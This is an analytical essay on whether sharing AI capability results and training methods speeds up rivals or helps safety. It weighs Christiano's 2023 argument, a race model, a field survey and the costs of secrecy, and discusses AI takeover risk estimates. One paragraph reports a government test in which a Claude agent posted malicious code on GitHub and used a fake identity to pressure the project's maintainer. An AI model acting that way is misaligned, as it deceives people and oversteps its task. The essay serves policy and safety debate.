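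Open models look worse on other measures. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten on those with secret ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate. All of these lags also count from the leading model's release rather than the end of its training. The web page on o1 estimates that OpenAI finished training it around June 2024, which would put R1 about seven months behind instead of four.

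Secrets account for only part of the delay. Moonshot's trouble in July suggests that it is short of chips, and a company without enough chips has to wait for computing power even if it knows exactly what to do. Moonshot also chose to sell Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before releasing its parameters, so 12 of the 64 days had nothing to do with catching up. The leaders also have advantages that followers can't get from a paper or essay. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) singles out reinforcement learning on live feedback from users as an area that closed laboratories could dominate, and a follower can't do much of that without a great many users.

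If missing information explains at most a few months of the gap, an outsider who correctly guesses one secret can hardly save a strong follower more time than that, and will usually save it much less. Even this smaller saving is more than readers of Kaplan's paper could have gained from another essay about it. Secrecy hurts weaker followers most, and DeepSeek's paper helped them far more than any outsider's guess did.

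That supply may not last. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot introduced the model with a launch post and no technical report. The company said that it had used substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and had reworked its training system so that extra compute gave steady returns, but it did not explain how. Anyone can now download the model, but a developer who wants to know how Moonshot trained it has to guess, as DeepSeek did in the autumn of 2024.

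## Weighing the harm against the benefits of open discussion

An essay that speeds up a follower by two days may still be worth publishing if it helps other people prepare. Safety researchers who expect large language models to become powerful can start studying them early, instead of spending years on other systems. Officials can begin work on a policy before they need it, as Buchanan's group did with the export controls.

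Open discussion can also create common knowledge, where everybody knows something and knows that the others know it too. This matters when nobody wants to act alone. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, thinks AI developers should pause part of their research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he did not say what anybody's position was. An employee who privately favours a pause can't tell how many colleagues agree until they say so openly.

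The benefits of discussion, like the harm, depend on what readers would have known anyway. Buchanan said that Kaplan's paper and GPT-3 had convinced him, so an essay about them could have added little. If Google's researchers learned nothing from commentary because they had read the paper, neither did safety researchers who had read it. The benefits can exceed the harm mainly because officials seldom read machine learning papers, while the people who train large models read them as part of their job.

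### Christiano's argument of 2023

In July 2023, Christiano (2023) made the fullest attempt to weigh the two sides in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, written at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. He argued that publishing what AI models can and can't do makes people considerably safer, even if it also attracts investment. He included test tasks, results, descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in the design of agents where these were hard to separate from the results. An agent here is a program that has a language model work through a task step by step, often using other software.

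Christiano thought the greatest danger over the next few years was that AI would take people by surprise. A company that underestimates what its model can do will also underestimate the damage from a theft, and so spend too little on security. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly assumes that its model can't distinguish a test from real use. He expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to be a main reason governments act, and guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

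He weighed this against two harms. People who had underestimated the models might invest more, and researchers might use the results to make faster progress. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as these harms. Someone who accepts his estimate of the benefits would therefore have reason to oppose publication only if they thought the harms were at least five times as large as he did.

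He put the harm so low partly because of overhangs, since easy gains used up now are not available later. For agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by a day now would slow it by half a day later, though he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day of safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, and in many cases far more. Researchers could then study failures in the systems that mattered, and governments would be paying attention.

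A short formula combines the two guesses:

V = r × w − 1

Here r is the number of days people get back later for each day they lose now, w is the value of a later day measured in present days, and V is the net gain. His central guesses of r = 0.5 and w = 2 give V = 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. He called the trade probably positive, which fits his remark that a later day could be worth much more than two present days.

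| Days recovered later per day lost now (r) | A later day is worth 1 present day | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

In the top row, acceleration now causes further acceleration later. Christiano noted that r must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI one day closer. He thought r was positive for software and for spending on machine learning, and well below zero for more or better chips. He gave no figure for chips, so the −0.5 is only illustrative. When r is negative, the extra value of later time makes acceleration worse.

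His other main reason was that by 2023 one more enthusiast for scaling added less than an earlier one had. Many people were already scaling up AI as fast as they could, and they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists. Government and laboratory policy seemed to respond more strongly to clear evidence and consensus. The people pushing hardest also worked with the models every day, so they learned less from published test results than outsiders did.

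Christiano added that progress depends on too many things for any one of them to have a giant effect. He felt that the effects people feared from new recruits, new ideas, press coverage and popular products added up to far more than 100 per cent of the variation in speed. This argument is weaker than it looks, because several causes can each be necessary for the same result. If a training run needs both chips and a willing executive, removing either one stops the run, so each can truthfully get full credit for it.

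### From capabilities to scaling

Christiano was writing about existing models, but he also thought it was worth knowing how capabilities would change, so a forecast of future models based on scaling laws has the same kind of benefit. However, developers can also use the laws to decide how to spend their money. One reader of *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* concluded that it was good to share test results and ways of getting more out of a finished model, but bad to share techniques for training the underlying model. By that standard, Kaplan's curves are both good and bad to share, because forecasters can use them to predict the next model and engineers can use them to choose its size.

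His point about enthusiasm also applies less well to 2020 than to 2023. In 2020 few people with large budgets believed in scaling, so one more believer could have made a difference. The leaders of Google and Meta were undecided, and hardly any officials were ready to act on a forecast.

On the other hand, low spending in 2020 left more easy gains for developers to use up early. Christiano thought higher investment in the past would quite clearly have slowed progress by 2023, and would probably have been good overall. In his most extreme example, people trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and more but worse computers. Further scaling would then have been prohibitively expensive and easier to regulate. On this view, an essayist who had persuaded Google to build a huge model in 2020 might have done some good. Christiano was less sure about speeding things up in 2023,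 and thought it harmful on balance, because society had by then begun to invest seriously in understanding AI.

The value of r depends heavily on the supply of chips. It is positive if a company buys up this year's supply and then has to wait for more, but it could be negative if the company's orders lead to new factories sooner. Christiano thought the argument about easy gains mattered more for agents than for investment in hardware. The essays on scaling supposedly did their harm by getting companies to buy more computing power, so his most reassuring numbers don't directly apply to them.

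### Replies to Christiano

Most of the argument in the comments was about agents. Christiano had suggested that faster progress on them might be good, because people can follow an agent's separate steps and good agents could do useful work using weaker models. A critic replied that developers would soon train whole agents with reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to inspect. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. DeepSeek's R1-Zero later showed that the critic was closer to the truth. But Christiano had also bet, correctly, that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning.

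The critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was good on balance. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano's case for sharing doesn't depend on his claim about safe agents, and Christiano agreed.

Another commenter replied that the main question should be what people would have tried anyway. If hobbyists are about to build a reckless agent, testing a similar one beforehand under controlled conditions adds almost no harm. Building a better one than they would have built is much harder to defend. The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance what people will try, and warned that every laboratory could end up building something only because it expects the others to.

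Publishing results could also lead laboratories to compete for the highest score on tests of dangerous abilities. A commenter who worried about this proposed publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. This approach still gives policymakers most of the warning, but gives companies less to boast about.

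Christiano expected to get half a day back later, but some doubted this. They argued that developers who work on agents early also learn how to use the next generation of models, so a gain now could lead to further gains later. Christiano had heard this argument about momentum but thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. One reader said the calculation made a more basic assumption, that the next big jump in capabilities would not be fatal, since a fatal jump would leave no later period in which to get time back.

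### When the later period arrives

That assumption looked less safe by the autumn of 2026. Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually. In September, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. In November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. In an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated the risk over the next year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

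Others also thought time had become scarce. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had helped publish OpenAI's compute trend in 2018. By September 2026, he was calling for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) described a fallback plan for a world without a global pause. The leading careful companies would stop just before superintelligence and use their whole lead for safety research, because the most advanced models would be the most useful for that research.

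If the later period has arrived, acceleration that looked nearly harmless in 2023 is now much more harmful. A day lost in late 2026 is one of the days that Christiano valued at double or more, and there may be little time left to regain half of it.

But information about capabilities has also become more valuable. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that the "obvious top priority" was to understand whether AI that could overthrow a government was three, six or twelve months away. A government can't plan for that without evidence about current models. Extra enthusiasm also has even less effect than in 2023, because every large developer is already scaling. Christiano's old conclusion therefore still holds for capability results, and may be stronger.

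For training methods, the benefits of open discussion do not outweigh the harm. In the November interview, Christiano said that the laboratories should stop improving algorithms that could leak or be quickly stolen. Constantin reports his reasoning that very unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Christiano thought better security would take at least months, and possibly a year. He reasoned that if the laboratories later slowed down to be careful, a rival with the stolen methods could carry on.

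His lectures included a good example of a warning that can teach officials a lot without teaching competitors anything about how to train a better model. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his description of a British government test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent used a second, fake identity to press for the code's acceptance.

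Christiano could be wrong about the dates. Josh Scott (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano, in his second lecture, also thought it reasonably likely that AI would keep progressing for another ten years before any slowdown. If control holds through those years, some of the most valuable days are still to come, and saving time for them still makes sense.

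People who share this concern also disagree about what openness is for. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious about a deal. That requires many people to understand the danger. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that involving the public is not very dangerous and that stopping AI too late would be far worse than regulating it too much. Alexander's fallback plan needs the careful companies to have a long lead, and they lose some of it whenever a follower learns one of their methods. Both plans are compatible with open discussion of what models can do, but outsiders explaining how to build them would harm only Alexander's plan much.

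### What people in the field thought in 2023

Soon after Christiano's post, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models could do in the real world. The staff member in charge expected this to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were greater, and surveyed the field before going ahead. The survey was meant to avoid the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of twenty people can release something even if the other nineteen think it harmful.

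The survey went to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and 30 replied. Of these, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, a narrow majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been in favour.

Respondents were less comfortable than the total suggests, as the first instinct of 11 people was to feel torn. One undecided respondent thought tests could give a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for responding if they revealed something dangerous. One supporter's view depended on cost. Funding a $5 million run to train a model on many games seemed bad, but small adjustments to existing models for under $1 million seemed fine.

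The survey also had serious limits. The organiser wanted to launch the programme and chose whom to ask, and said so at the start of the email. Replies were not anonymous, although many people in the field depend on the same funder. The organiser was also married to Christiano, but disclosed this and said that his evaluation team could not apply. Everyone who replied already worked on the risks, so the survey can't show what other people would accept. Most importantly, the survey was about measuring capabilities, so support for the programme doesn't imply support for essays telling companies to build larger models.

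### When rivals can see each other

When laboratories publish their capabilities, each can also see how it compares with the others. This can make them race more cautiously or more recklessly, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a mathematical model of when each happens. In it, developers compete for a technology that gives the winner a large advantage, and they can improve their chances by neglecting safety. The result depends on decisiveness, meaning how reliably the more capable developer wins.

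One simple way to express decisiveness, used here only as an illustration, is:

P = x^d / (x^d + y^d)

The decisiveness of a race, d, determines how much an advantage in capability improves a developer's chance of winning. A developer that is 5 per cent more capable than its rival wins 50 per cent of the time at d = 0, 51 per cent at d = 1, 62 per cent at d = 10 and 92 per cent at d = 50. Cutting corners to gain a small edge therefore makes sense only when d is high.

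Emery-Xu and his co-authors compared races in which developers know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. When decisiveness is low, the race is safe in all three cases. As decisiveness rises, the race is at first most dangerous when developers know only their own capability, because a developer may wrongly believe that it is behind and take risks to catch up. Knowing everyone's capability becomes the most dangerous case only when the race is highly decisive, since developers who can see that they are nearly tied then have a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

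Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that openness about capabilities seems helpful, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. This supports publishing in 2020 more than in 2026. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could overthrow a government, a race to build it may be very decisive. However, the result concerns rivals' knowledge of each other's strength. A follower that reads how to train a better model becomes stronger, which is a different kind of harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

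### The cost of secrecy

Withholding research can also do harm. One researcher came to AI safety believing in secrecy but had turned against it by 2023, after seeing it in practice. The researcher argued that secrecy slows safety research more than it slows work on capabilities. Researchers who build more powerful models share ideas freely, test them quickly and learn from the failures. If safety researchers keep their ideas within small trusted groups, fewer people can correct or build on them, and newcomers have a harder time entering the field.

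Secrecy also makes ideas look more dangerous than they are. People who think they have found a hazardous technique are reluctant to test it or even search for earlier work on it. The researcher had repeatedly heard of supposedly dangerous ideas that had been published years earlier and had produced mixed results. Claiming to hold such a secret also brings status, and nobody can check the claim. Some people even avoided sharing publicly available papers, which left safety researchers less informed about AI than the people they worried about.

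This critic thought a new technique that makes training a hundred times faster should usually stay private. But the critic would keep an idea secret only if there was strong evidence that it greatly improves capabilities and works at scale, the field did not already know it, and it had no particular use for safety. A summary of Kaplan's paper does not meet these conditions, because the field already knew the results.

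The evidence for this is one person's experience. The critic's assumption that capabilities researchers share their work is also weaker now, because the leading laboratories keep much of their research secret. Researchers at these laboratories can still share their work with thousands of colleagues, though, an advantage that outside safety researchers lack.

The critic also thought that capabilities research works like an efficient market, in which others have already tried most easy ideas. But between 2020 and 2022, Google's leaders passed up an investment that they could easily afford, and several developers copied OpenAI's mistaken advice about training text. Outsiders can occasionally see something valuable that a rich laboratory has missed, so the critic's exception for powerful new techniques matters in practice.

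### Judging a particular piece

Writers can't calculate the balance of harm and benefit precisely, but some features of a piece shift it a good deal. A piece does more harm the more it adds to what the laboratory published, especially if it suggests what to try next. The harm is also greater if the piece reaches people at a trailing laboratory that is still undecided about scaling. The benefit is greater if it reaches researchers or officials who would otherwise learn the same thing much later. Telling officials something that engineers already know is therefore close to ideal.

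A plain summary of the Chinchilla paper, published in the spring of 2022, would have described a clear and valuable next step, which was to train smaller models on more text. But the same advice was in DeepMind's paper, which was free to read, and a team about to spend millions on a training run had every reason to read it. Researchers at Google, Meta and several Asian companies had already trained very large models, so they needed no persuading that such models were worth building. A summary could have helped a small developer who had missed the paper. Safety researchers could also have learned from it to expect better models from the same chips and to watch the supply of text. Both effects would probably have been small, and the case for publishing was good.

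Publishing an inference about a method that a laboratory has withheld is much riskier. Suppose an outsider had worked out and published in October 2024 that OpenAI could have trained o1 mainly by rewarding correct answers, with no second network to judge the reasoning. A company without a reinforcement learning programme could have started one months before DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. Safety researchers would have had the same few months' notice, but most of them lacked the chips to make much use of it. The outsider could have given them most of the benefit by explaining only that reasoning models were likely to keep improving, which OpenAI's own charts already suggested, and either leaving out the method or sending it privately to people who test models.

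Such guesses are often wrong, and a wrong one wastes the time of safety researchers as well as companies trying to catch up. An outsider who cannot test an idea should not assume that it is powerful enough to need hiding. But if there is good reason to believe the idea would work, publishing the details is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2024, because a careful company may soon need every month of its lead.

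Forecasts written for officials usually have the best balance of benefit to harm. Suppose that in late 2026 someone combines public test results to estimate when AI agents will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack on their own. The forecast would probably do little to help developers, because the leading ones have better information about their own models and the followers have already committed to scaling. It might recommend stronger security or a rule about testing, and an official who learns of the danger six months earlier could use that time to write the rule.

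The forecast can still do harm if it presents AI as a race that the first country to finish will win outright, much as *Situational Awareness* did. An official who believes that a tiny lead will decide the outcome has a motive to cut corners, like the developers in the race model. A writer who lacks good evidence for that claim can leave it out and still give the same dates and test results.
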